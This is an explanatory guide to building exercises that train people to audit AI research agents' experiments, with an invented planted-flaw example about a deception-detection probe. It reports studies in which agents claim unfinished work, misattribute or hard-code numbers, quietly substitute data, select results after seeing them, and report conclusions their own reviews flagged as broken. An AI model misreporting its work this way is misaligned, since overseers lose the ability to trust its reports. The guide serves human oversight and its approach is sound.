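# Practice exercises for learning to check AI-generated experiments

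## What has to be checked, and why people practise it

A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and writes up experiments with little human help. Such agents work fast. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine of them wrote 135 manuscripts following up on existing science papers, taking about fourteen hours each on average. Someone has to decide which results to believe, a skill researchers have mostly picked up while running their own experiments. Practice exercises are meant to teach this skill directly. The trainee examines an agent's work, commits to a verdict, and soon learns whether it was right.

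### What the checker receives

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent the central question of a study that other researchers had written up but not yet made public. The study was about the "personas" of language models, the characters that a model can take on, and how far anyone can control them. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose program that lets a model use tools and delegate tasks. It had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented graphics processors and the open web to produce a paper fit for a top machine-learning conference. People fixed a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer prose, but the agent did everything else.

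The agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring and comparing three methods. It tried one, got some encouraging numbers, and stopped exploring after about five hours. Later it tested a rival method on an equal training budget. The comparison overturned the paper's main claim, and the agent finished with a negative result. It handed back the paper and a sprawling set of folders, including a single script to reproduce every result. The researchers also had the raw record of the model's calls.

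A research package is everything an agent hands over: the paper, the code, the data and the logs of its runs. A checker uses these parts for different purposes. Suppose a paper gives an average over five training runs. The code may well contain a loop over five runs, but only the logs will show that two of them crashed. The checker can recompute the average from the data. Lee and colleagues' rules require every number in an agent's paper to trace to an entry in the agent's logs.

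A checker finds errors much less reliably with only the report than with the rest of the package. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *DiscoveryAgent*, using an AI auditor. They altered 25 of 50 claims from an agent's research to inflate the results, and asked the auditor to identify the altered ones. Its F1 score was 0.965 with the full record of the research and 0.268 with the report alone. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of accusations that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) sets up a similar comparison for flaws in the code, such as a training set that includes the test data. A reader of the finished paper might see that flaw only as an unusually good score.

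### Three questions

The checker of a research package has three things to find out:

1. Does the paper match what the agent did?
2. Does what the agent did support the conclusion?
3. Was the experiment worth running?

A paper can pass on one of these and fail on another, and the personas paper is an example. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code the agent had saved, looking for experiments or data that it had hidden or misrepresented to make a better story. They found none. This search was narrower than tracing every number to its run, but within that limit the paper matched the work. Most papers may do worse, since 114 of 135 failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check.

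The researchers who wrote the original human study then graded the agent's paper and rejected it, giving it 2 points out of 6. Several of their objections concern the step from evidence to conclusion. The agent seemed to have picked its main traits by hand, its training data were small for no stated reason, and one of its measures looked circular. In its own last review of the draft, the agent had raised a related doubt about how a fixed list of words could measure verbosity rather than topic. A checker could confirm every figure in the paper and miss all of these problems. The same team's second experiment, on detecting when the data given to a model for tables have drifted from what it expects, provides an even clearer example. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal of that kind exists. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the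 corresponding human paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The tests did fail, but a handful of failures cannot support a claim about all possible signals.

Sometimes a checker has to try a result elsewhere to see that the conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weaker teacher, and 1 if it performed as well as it could. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 in five more days. Anthropic then tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and saw no statistically significant gain. It tried only one idea, with a simple way of scoring, so the method may still work at that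 scale. Even so, a checker who had confirmed the 0.97 would have had grounds for a conclusion only about the two small models in the original experiment.

Whether an experiment was worth running is a matter of research taste, meaning judgement about which questions, designs and results are worth pursuing or believing. In the personas case, the reviewers could not see why the agent's set of traits mattered, though they found one result potentially interesting, that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more widely. Such verdicts are the hardest to check. Kirgis and colleagues concede that the reviewers may have preferred their own approach, since they knew that an AI had written the paper and had spent months answering the same question in their own way. Lee and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by having scientists choose the research directions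 beforehand, so their graders can judge whether a paper meets the scientist's conditions without judging whether the research was worth doing.

For *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), the research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists who use agents. They want to check which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for, which files it opened and whether its results reproduce. Checking the files is more about permission than correctness, since an agent can reach a correct result using confidential data it had no authority to read.

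These checks don't have to be slow. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the Anthropic work, reports that Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have spent proposing them. However, they had chosen a problem where a single number measures success, and even there some agents found ways to raise the number without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues expect ideas to become harder to verify if agents keep optimising for outcomes alone.

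### Why ordinary research is poor practice

Deliberate practice is repeated work on tasks designed to improve one specific skill, at the edge of one's ability and with prompt feedback. The term comes from *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993), which lists the conditions under which practice works best: the learner tries to improve, the task suits what the learner already knows, informative feedback follows immediately, and the learner repeats the same or similar tasks. Ideally, a teacher designs the tasks and diagnoses the errors.

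Ericsson and colleagues distinguish deliberate practice from paid work, where people have to perform well immediately and so rely on methods they already trust. They give the example of a baseball batter, who may face 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, of which one or two test a particular weakness. In three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher, the batter gets several hundred chances, and the pitcher can aim at the weakness every time.

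Their paper also makes a much bigger claim, that differences between elite performers closely follow the amount of deliberate practice they have done. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, set out to replicate the study behind it. The case for exercises in checking depends only on the more modest claim that people improve little at a task when nobody tells them how they did.

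By that standard, a working researcher is badly placed to learn checking. *Research Taste Exercises* (Olah, 2021) points out that testing a research idea often takes months, so researchers get only a few pieces of feedback a year on their choice of problems. Checkers often get none. Someone who passes a flawed result will usually never find out, because the error comes to light only if somebody repeats the experiment or builds something on it that fails, and someone who rejects a sound result is just as unlikely to find out. Ericsson and colleagues hold that without adequate feedback even highly motivated people improve only minimally. If they are right, someone could review experiments for years and get little better at it.

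An exercise can supply the missing feedback by using errors that somebody already knows about. The organiser adds a deliberate error, called a planted flaw, to a research package and records where it is and what it changes in an answer key. The trainee searches for an hour or an afternoon, then compares notes with the key. The trainee gets feedback the same day, including on missed errors, which people almost never learn about in real work.

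The key lists only the flaws that the organiser knows about. An agent's work may also contain natural flaws, which are errors that nobody planted, and a trainee who finds one will look mistaken until somebody investigates. Nobody can write a key for whether an experiment was worth running, so the best substitute is the opinion of someone with a good record. In one of Olah's exercises, a learner writes down a list of research ideas, has a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the disagreements. Olah acknowledges that this feedback is noisier than carrying out the idea, but suggests the exercise because a learner can get much more of it.

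Mentors, though, are in short supply. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship programme in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from that field in the last quarter of 2025. According to the interviews, organisations have too few senior people to supervise newcomers. Each senior person can mentor only a limited number before the quality drops, so even organisations with money to hire more look for recruits who need hardly any supervision. Interviewees also said that experienced engineers notice when AI-generated code is badly designed and send it back with corrections, while junior engineers often accept it uncritically and build up tangled code that someone has to rewrite.

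MATS Research presents these as impressions from interviews. The study did not compare how many flaws senior and junior engineers caught in the same output, and the impressions concern code rather than experiments. If the contrast is real, senior engineers may have learned to spot bad work over the years, or people who were always good at spotting it may have been the ones who became senior. An exercise would have something to teach only if the first explanation is right.

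### The four exercises

In an audit with planted bugs, the trainee has a limited time to find the errors in a research package and say what each one changes. Some packages in the set should have no serious flaws, so that trainees gain nothing by condemning everything.

Independent replication means producing the agent's result again without relying on its code, and explaining any difference. Agents can do part of this work, but *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), a paper by the builders of one such agent, Faraday, argues that people should keep up the skill and inspect what the agents report. Faraday failed to replicate several results that its builders had good reason to trust.

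In blind review, the trainee judges an agent-written paper without knowing where it came from, then compares their judgement with that of experienced reviewers. Of all the exercises, this comes closest to practising research taste.

In an auditing game, one team hides a flaw and another looks for it, so the hiding team can adapt to whatever the searchers have learned.

No controlled trial seems to have tested whether any of the four exercises makes people better at checking agent-run experiments, let alone whether they could replace years of doing research. Such a trial would give an exercise to some trainees but not to similar others, then test both groups on packages neither had seen. Searches of preprints posted since mid-2025 found none, though they could have missed a trial published only in a journal.

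The nearest comparison tests a tool. Queen and colleagues gave eight people one hour with an agent's paper that contained planted errors. Four had only the paper and the code, while the other four also had the saved record of the research and an AI audit agent to question about it. The group with the audit agent found an average of 3.50 planted errors per person. The other group found one error in total, an average of 0.25. The size of this gap means little because there were so few participants and the two kinds of help were given together. The unaided group's low score is more informative. It suggests that there is plenty of room for training, or at least that an hour with the paper and the code is too short.

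The nearest thing to a training exercise comes from programming classes. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students on an introductory course at the University of Auckland. The students described a program in plain language and a model wrote it. Whenever the code passed its tests, the system tried to swap in a version that ran but contained a bug. Compared with errors that arose from their own prompts, students more often repaired these planted bugs by editing the code directly, and more often succeeded at the next attempt. But all the students worked with planted bugs, so there is no untrained group for comparison. Students could also see from the tests when their code was wrong, whereas a person checking an experiment gets no such warning and must first decide whether there is an error to look for.

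## What goes wrong in experiments run by AI agents

An exercise teaches trainees to catch only the flaws it contains. Suppose an organiser expects agents to invent results, and so plants numbers that appear nowhere in the agent's files. Trainees will learn to search the files for each number in the paper and to trust any number they find there. They will then miss most of an agent's unsupported numbers, which usually do appear somewhere in its files. The organiser therefore needs to know which mistakes agents make on their own.

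### Papers that do not match the work

Much of the evidence comes from 135 papers that AI agents wrote for an October 2026 study by Lee and colleagues. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, supplied 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Each problem was an unpublished follow-up to an existing paper, usually the scientist's own, with a list of conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, with no time limit. They received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions.

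Lee and colleagues turned the conditions into lists of questions and had an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answer them from the paper, code and logs. The questions covered integrity (such as whether the code does what the paper describes), whether the package was complete, and whether the science met the scientist's standard. The judge graded every paper four times, and a paper passed a question only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings. A paper that failed any integrity question failed the integrity check.

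No paper met all the conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents never passed. Those six still scored zero when Lee and colleagues relaxed the rule to let a paper through with 90% of its integrity questions passed, so they were not failing on just one technicality each.

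The most common fault, found in 90 papers, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. The reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85 papers, and in 68 the agent claimed to have finished work it had not done. Open cheating was rare. Only two papers presented hard-coded results (typed into the program in advance) as though the program had computed them.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-examined the judge's written reasons. In typical cases, an agent reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs recorded 320, or ten random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) when it had used nine. Another agent described a term in a physical model that its final simulation never applied.

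These are real mismatches, but training for 320 passes instead of 400 may not change the conclusion. The integrity check fails a paper either way, so the conclusions of some of the 114 papers that failed may still be correct. An organiser who plants this kind of flaw has to choose a mismatch that changes the conclusion.

*SciCoQA* (2026), a study of how well papers agree with their code, gives instructions for creating three kinds of mismatch between the two. The code may do something the paper doesn't mention, it may leave out something the paper describes, or it may handle a step differently from the paper. A trainee can find the last two kinds by looking in the code for each step the paper describes, but has to start from the code to find a step the paper doesn't mention.

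An AI agent can check its own work and still miss that it is unfinished. In one of Lee and colleagues' cases, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings each, but its launch script included them at only one setting. The agent then wrote a program to check that everything had run, and copied the list of expected runs from that same script. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. A reader would have to compare the results with the original plan, rather than the launch script, to find the missing runs.

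Lee and colleagues examined the records of 64 papers and found that in 58 the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing the problem.

The figure of 114 is only as reliable as the judge, which was also the model behind the best-scoring agent. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again with the same questions, it passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed 6. The exact pass rate is therefore uncertain. Both judges found the fewest faults in the papers from OpenAI's agents and the most in those from agents built on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so the broad ranking held up in this small sample. Lee and colleagues compared their judge with the scientists. It agreed with all 41 of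 the scientists' points about whether a paper had met its goal, but the comparison did not test the integrity verdicts.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

A number that contradicts the evidence may be invented, or it may be misattributed, meaning that it is in the agent's files but the paper reports it for the wrong experiment, metric or run. To find out which is more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers by hand from 18 of the papers. They found that 45 were not results, 158 traced back to the right result, and 53 had no support. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and 6 were not in the files. After an adjustment for how the team chose its sample, about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed.

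In one of the papers, the agent wrote that a component called the raw-sensor encoder obtained a result of 0.1000. A checker could trace the number like this:

1. Note what the number is supposed to be, which is a measured result for this encoder.
2. Search the agent's files for 0.1000. It appears 24 times, so someone who only wanted to know whether the number existed would stop here and accept it.
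3. Read the label attached to each match. The closest match is in a list of training settings, so somebody or something chose that value before the run, and nobody measured it.
4. Look for any match that gives 0.1000 as this encoder's result. There is none, so the claim has no support.

Other errors do more obvious damage. One agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 (1 is a perfect match) for its new method, but the figure came from the baseline meant for comparison. Another reported an error of 0.045 that was a standard deviation from a different experiment. In another case, an agent reported the result from a single seed instead of the average over three.

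In the labelled samples, simply searching the agent's files for each reported number accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Agents record thousands of values, and a short decimal will match one of them by chance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues demonstrated this by taking numbers from the papers and adding 7 to the last digit. They found that 88% of the altered numbers still appeared somewhere in the files.

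The same result weakens the claim that agents mostly misattribute numbers and seldom invent them. If almost any number matches something, an invented one often will too, and the labellers would then have counted it as coming from the wrong source. One paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of quantum operations, and the match was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. The agent is unlikely to have copied its result from that line. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe such unrelated matches as few but do not count them. The 6 missing numbers are not proven inventions either, since an agent may compute a value and not save it. The distinction matters less for a trainee, because looking for the run that produced the number catches both errors.

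Agents also measure the wrong thing when they repeat other people's work. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers. While 72 attempts succeeded, 46 failed mainly because the agent ran the wrong experiment and 38 because it measured the wrong object, such as a different model.

### Four pitfalls in designing and selecting experiments

A paper can match its code and logs and still rest on a bad experiment. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults of this kind. The task was to decide whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. The researchers invented it themselves, so neither agent could have seen the answers in training. Both agents date from 2025 and ran on models that are now old, so their error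 rates may not hold for current agents. The tests are still useful because each one shows how to detect a particular fault.

The first pitfall is poor benchmark choice. A method looks better if its inventor tests it only on easy data. Luo and colleagues asked the agents to pick four of 20 datasets, which were graded into five levels from easy to very hard. The agents couldn't see the grades. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best existing score on each dataset, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were, in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice.

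Data leakage happens when information from the test data reaches a model before the test, for example when the training set includes the test data. To catch it, the team flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a perfect method should then score only about 80% or 70%, because its correct answers disagree with the flipped labels. A much higher score means something is wrong.

Neither agent had looked at the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 scored above 97% in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated, and it did not always disclose this in the paper. The trap was designed to detect leakage but exposed this substitution instead. Leakage does occur in newer agents' work. Lee and colleagues' judge found that 23 of the 135 papers had used held-out data during development.

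Metric misuse means reporting the measure that makes a result look best instead of the one that suits the question. For example, a test for a rare disease that calls everybody healthy will have high accuracy but find no patients, so a paper that reports only its accuracy would mislead. Luo and colleagues gave the agents two equally good measures and arranged the data so that one would come out lower. They found no sign that the agents favoured the higher one. Instead, Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order in which the measures were listed. In all 20 runs where the instructions listed a particular measure first, it reported only that one. The AI Scientist v2 reported other measures in place of both in 16 of 40 runs. A checker therefore can't assume from an odd choice of metric that the agent was trying to make its result look better.

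The last pitfall is selection after seeing results. If someone tries twenty useless methods on the same test data and reports only the best, it will look better than chance through luck. Choosing the best random seed is a small version of the same mistake. Luo and colleagues tested the part of each agent that decides which experiment to take forward. They showed it five candidates, then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the swap but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory chose it 1% of the time before the swap and 10% afterwards.

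This problem persists in newer models. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) gave models simulated data in which every effect was zero. A Claude Sonnet model reported a statistically significant effect in 74% of cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. A single test at the usual threshold would find one in 5% of cases. Claude showed no such selection on another dataset, so the behaviour seems to depend on the task as well as the model. The finished paper may contain only the analysis that worked, leaving the number of attempts visible only in the logs.

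### Problems the agent noticed and left in

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight agents on 100 research tasks each and had an AI judge check the 800 resulting packages for 45 kinds of failure. The most common failure, found in 82.5% of packages, was that the agent identified a serious problem while reviewing its own work but reported the same conclusion anyway.

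One agent compared a simple forecasting model with an LSTM, a type of neural network, for predicting how much energy a building's heating and cooling would need. The agent opened its abstract by reporting that the simple model had beaten the LSTM by 22.4%. The arithmetic was correct, but the LSTM had hardly learned anything. It accounted for about 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent had noted that more than 60% was typical. In its review section, the agent called this result "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the LSTM or added a simple comparison with one line of code, but it did neither.

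This is a good flaw for beginners, since a trainee can find it by comparing the agent's review with the abstract. But if the organiser takes a package from a real agent, it may already contain the agent's own description of its worst natural flaw, and a trainee who finds that description gets more practice at reading than at checking.

Fei and colleagues' judge also found negative results buried or left out in 78.1% of packages, and conclusions that the method did not support in 77.5%. Invented results were much rarer among the strongest models. The judge found them in 3 of 100 packages from Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 36 of 100 from Qwen3.7-Max. These percentages are rough. On 50 packages that human experts had also labelled, the judge found 81% of the failures the experts had labelled, and 85% of the failures it reported were correct. Fei and colleagues do not report its accuracy for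 each kind of failure. The judge recorded an average of about 16 kinds of failure per package, which suggests a low threshold for some of them.

Kirgis and colleagues attribute their agents' poor results partly to weak judgement. The agents could not tell when to act on substantive feedback, and they struggled to come up with new ideas when experiments disproved their first ones. Flaws like these aren't found in any single file and would be very hard to plant in a practice exercise.

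### What a checker can see without the logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah also measured how much seeing the logs and code, as well as the paper, helps an auditor detect faults. For each of their four pitfalls, they assembled 200 cases, half with the fault and half without, adding faults by hand where the agents had produced too few. An AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged each case. It was right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, when guessing would have given 50%, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code as well. The share of faulty cases it detected rose from 47.0% to 78.3%, but even with the logs and code it wrongly flagged 30.0% of the sound cases.

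The gain was largest for data leakage, from 45.5% to 80.0%, as expected for a fault in the code that splits the data. It was smallest for poor benchmark choice, from 57.5% to 72.5%, and the auditor wrongly flagged 42% of the sound cases. An auditor can see in the logs which datasets the agent passed over, but whether the agent had a good reason is a matter of opinion, so an organiser would find it hard to write a firm answer key.

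The auditor is an old model, and current models do better on planted flaws. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes work by Chelate and Heuer in which AI reviewers found nearly every flaw planted in statistical scripts, but also flagged between 17% and 50% of the correct scripts. It also cites Baumgärtner and Gurevych, who found that the best models detected only 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code. The two studies used different material, so the gap could have several causes. For example, the flaws people plant may be easier to spot than natural ones. Exercise writers can guard against this by copying flaws from real agents' work.

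The table below lists flaws that an organiser could copy into an exercise. The frequencies come from different agents, tasks and judges, so they can help an organiser choose which flaws to include but shouldn't be used to rank them.

| Kind of flaw | How common, where known | Where it shows | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper describes a different method from the one in the code | 90 of 135 papers (Lee and colleagues); 72.1% of 800 packages (Fei and colleagues) | Code, read beside the methods section | Match each described step to a line of code, then look for steps in the code that the paper omits |
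| Misattributed number | About four in five unsupported numbers (Alfaqeeh and colleagues) | Result files | Find the run that produced the number, and confirm the model, metric and statistic |
| Claimed work that the agent never did | 68 of 135 papers (Lee and colleagues) | Original plan and run logs | Count finished runs against the plan, not against the agent's own checklist |
| Test data used in development | 23 of 135 papers (Lee and colleagues) | Code that loads and splits the data | Find every place where the program opens the test data; compare the score with the highest one possible |
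| Supplied data replaced by a subset or by generated data | 7 of 40 runs, not always disclosed (*The More You Automate, the Less You See*) | Data-loading code and logs | Count the examples used and compare with the supplied dataset |
| Easy benchmarks chosen | 47.1% of one agent's choices came from the easiest level (*The More You Automate, the Less You See*) | Planning logs | List the datasets the agent rejected and look for its reasons |
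| Requested metric replaced | 68.1% of 800 packages (Fei and colleagues) | Task instructions and evaluation code | Compare the metrics requested, computed and reported |
| Selection after seeing results | No reliable overall rate | Logs of every run, including abandoned ones | Count the attempts and find out when and how the agent chose the one it reported |
| Broken baseline | No reliable overall rate; misreported baseline results in 15 of 135 papers (Lee and colleagues) | Baseline's training log | Compare the baseline with published scores and with a trivial prediction |
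| Negative results buried or omitted | 78.1% of 800 packages (Fei and colleagues) | Agent's review notes and result files | Read the abstract against the agent's own list of problems |
| Conclusion that the method cannot support | 77.5% of 800 packages (Fei and colleagues) | Paper's conclusion, read beside the experimental design | Ask what result would have counted against the claim, and whether the experiment could have produced it |
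| Hard-coded result | 2 of 135 papers (Lee and colleagues) | Main script | Trace which part of the program ran, and change the input to see whether the output changes |

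## How to build and run an audit with planted bugs

Most of the work in building an audit is making sure that the experiment worked before the organiser planted a flaw in it, and that the flaw matters.

In an invented example, an agent studied whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, can detect when the model's answers are deceptive. The agent wrote 400 questions, told the model to lie when answering half of them, and asked each question in five wordings, which gave 2,000 answers. It trained the probe on 80% of the answers and tested it on the rest. Its plan required 90% accuracy before anyone used the probe to flag deceptive answers automatically.

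In the sound version of this experiment, all five wordings of a question go into either the training set or the test set. The probe scores 71%, and the paper concludes that it isn't good enough. In the version given to trainees, the wordings are split across both sets. The agent reports 94% and recommends the probe.

### Making the package

The organiser first chooses a finished experiment, preferably a small one, because the organiser will have to run it several times and trainees may want to run it too. The probe, for example, trains in under a minute. A project that took an agent six days looks more like real work, but nobody could test a suspicion about it in an afternoon. An agent's experiment comes with the sprawling folders and logs that trainees will meet later. An experiment done by a person and replicated by others is more likely to be sound, but it often comes without logs.

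The next step is to re-run the experiment and confirm that it has no existing errors. Reiter's *Do a sanity check on your experiments* describes ReproHum, a project that looked at reproducing experiments from five language technology papers. Every paper the team reproduced had bugs, reporting errors or similar problems. Agents' papers are no less prone to these problems, so the organiser should assume that a package is flawed until someone shows otherwise.

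Running the agent's code again takes little effort and exposes crashes and misreported numbers, but it will repeat a leak or a wrong metric. A second person can catch those by rewriting the data split and the scoring from the paper's description. This may take a day, but it is worth doing for any package that many trainees will use. Running the experiment with several random seeds shows how much the result varies by chance. If the probe's accuracy ranges from 69% to 73%, a flaw that raises it to 74% is too close to chance variation to be useful.

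One person's approval isn't enough to call an item clean. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained AI critics at OpenAI to find errors in ChatGPT's answers. They showed reviewers answers that a person had rated "flawless" but in which a critic had reported a problem, along with the critique. In 24% of cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw "flawless" answers without a critique rated them that poorly only 6% of the time. An organiser can therefore use an AI checker to look for natural flaws before calling an item clean. Small errors that don't change the conclusion can stay if the organiser lists them.

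Then the organiser plants one flaw. Inventing one is quick, but people tend to choose familiar kinds. *BugGen* (2025), a paper on hardware design, notes that engineers who insert bugs by hand favour the parts of a design they know best, where existing checks are concentrated. Drawing the kind of flaw at random from a list of agents' known failures avoids this bias. Planting a single flaw makes the feedback clear, because the trainee either found it or didn't. Real machine-learning code often has several faults at once, so a harder set might include packages with two.

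The organiser can plant the flaw in the code or data before the experiment runs, or in the finished results. Editing the results takes minutes. But if the organiser imitates a data leak by changing 71% to 94% in the paper, the logs will still show 71%, and the trainee will find a misreported number instead of a leak. Flaws planted before the run may also be more realistic. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compared artificial faults with real ones by checking which test inputs exposed each. Faults put into the data or training code behaved more like real faults than faults put directly into a trained model. The disadvantage of planting a flaw this early is that the model has to be trained again.

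For the probe, the organiser changes one line so that the program splits the 2,000 answers at random instead of keeping answers to the same question together. They rerun everything and update the paper, figures and logs to match. They also remove anything that would reveal the change, such as a comment about grouping by question, a recent file date or an entry in the version history.

The second run is needed to confirm that the conclusion changes, because the organiser can't safely predict this. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a real case in which a very similar leak lowered a probe's accuracy. The data consisted of pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split put one example of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that had learned the first would tend to get the second wrong. At one layer of the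 model, the probe's accuracy was 24% with the random split and 56% when the pairs stayed together. In the invented example, all five wordings of a question have the same label, so the leak raises the probe's accuracy.

Some planted flaws are not really flaws. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested AI reviewers on hardware modules that each came in a correct and a buggy version. Six of the 120 "buggy" modules behaved the same as the correct ones and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the reviewers seemed to miss. In a training exercise, a trainee who correctly reports no bug in such an item will be marked wrong.

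A second run also can't show whether an unusual design choice is a flaw. To check that, the organiser can use a procedure from *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models notice flaws planted in published experiment designs. A person sees the original and altered designs side by side, without knowing which is which, and picks the sounder one. The person then learns what the flaw was and judges it valid, ambiguous or invalid. If colleagues who do this call the change defensible, or find the same weakness in the original, the organiser should choose another flaw.

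The answer key comes next, while the details are fresh. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs into ChatGPT's code, and had them describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. This is a good model, since the organiser will be comparing the key with descriptions that trainees write. It also makes marking more consistent. People agreed much more often on whether a critique had found a particular described bug than on whether the critique was thorough. The key for the probe might look like this:

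| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Location | The line in the data-preparation script that assigns answers to the training and test sets |
| What is wrong | Different wordings of the same question are in both sets |
| Evidence | Every question in the test set also appears in the training set |
| Consequence | With questions kept together, accuracy falls from 94% to 71%, below the 90% the plan required, so the recommendation fails |
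| Also accept | "The probe may be recognising questions instead of deception", if the trainee points to the overlap |
| Do not accept | "The test set is too small"; with 400 test answers, chance would move the score by only about two points either way |
| Harmless errors | One figure has a misspelt axis label |

Finally, the organiser adds clean items, because a set with only buggy ones can't show how often reviewers reject correct work. Across 12 models, Mahmud's AI reviewers rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times.

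The sound version of the probe experiment can serve as a clean item with no extra work. Comparing trainees who saw it with trainees who saw the flawed version shows whether they were responding to the flaw or just to the topic. No trainee should see both. However, the result is a disappointing 71% in the sound version and an impressive 94% in the flawed one. If the whole set follows that pattern, trainees will learn to reject strong results. The set therefore needs some clean items with strong results, and some flaws that make a method look worse than it is. Trainees should know that some items are clean, but not how many.

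### Running the session

Ninety minutes is a reasonable time limit for the probe. McAleese and colleagues' contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes to review one answer, and the code was usually short. A research package is much bigger. Reiter suggests that spending an hour or two looking over random samples of the data, the model's outputs and the evaluation results will catch many problems. With a shorter limit, trainees have to decide what to check first and can review more packages in a day. With a longer one, they have time to run their own test, which they may need to find out what a flaw changes.

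Trainees should normally get the whole package, including the logs, because many flaws are invisible without them. Withholding the logs makes sense if the trainees' real job will be to review only papers and code. The organiser also has to decide whether trainees may run the code or use an AI assistant. If they can't run the code, they have to reason from what they read instead of running it to confirm a suspicion. The rules should be the same for everyone so that the results are comparable.

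Each trainee then hands in a written verdict before discussing the package with anyone, giving the location of the flaw, its consequence and their confidence as a percentage. This detail is needed because people can be right for the wrong reasons, though a bare "flawed" or "sound" would be quicker to mark. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects correct and flawed solutions to hard problems, with experts' notes on the errors, and scores a checker's verdict separately from whether it identified the actual error. The two scores can differ widely. In Mahmud's study, one model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled 74% of the buggy modules as buggy but correctly explained only 41% of them.

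The form should put the evidence first and the verdict last. Mahmud tried both orders with AI reviewers. In 15 responses that began with a verdict, the reasoning that followed led to the opposite conclusion. Moving the reason ahead of the verdict raised the accuracy of three weaker models by an average of 8 percentage points. People may not behave like these models, but changing the order of a form takes no extra work.

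The organiser gives feedback the same day by showing the answer key, correcting the flawed line and rerunning the experiment in front of the trainees. Doing this after each package is better for teaching, because trainees can use what they have learned on the next one. Waiting until the end of the set makes the scores easier to compare, since nobody gets help halfway through.

The trainees' confidence also helps to explain their mistakes. Someone who was 95% sure that the probe experiment was sound probably has a gap in their method, whereas someone who was 55% sure may have run out of time. Trainees should also be able to challenge the answer key. All 12 reviewers failed on only one module in Mahmud's set, because the specification didn't match the supposedly correct module. When several trainees make the same "mistake", the organiser should check the key before correcting them.

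### Two trainees and one probe

Suppose two trainees, Ines and Daniel, get the flawed version of the probe package. The trainees, their results, and the experiment are all invented.

Ines thinks 94% is high for such a small classifier. She asks what else the probe could have learned that would give the same score. She notices that each question number appears on five rows of the data. She lists the question numbers in the test set and searches for them in the training set. The test set has 269 different questions, and all of them are also in the training set.

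A random split would produce this. Each test answer has four siblings, each with roughly a one-in-five chance of also landing in the test set. The chance that all four do, leaving none in training, is about 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625.

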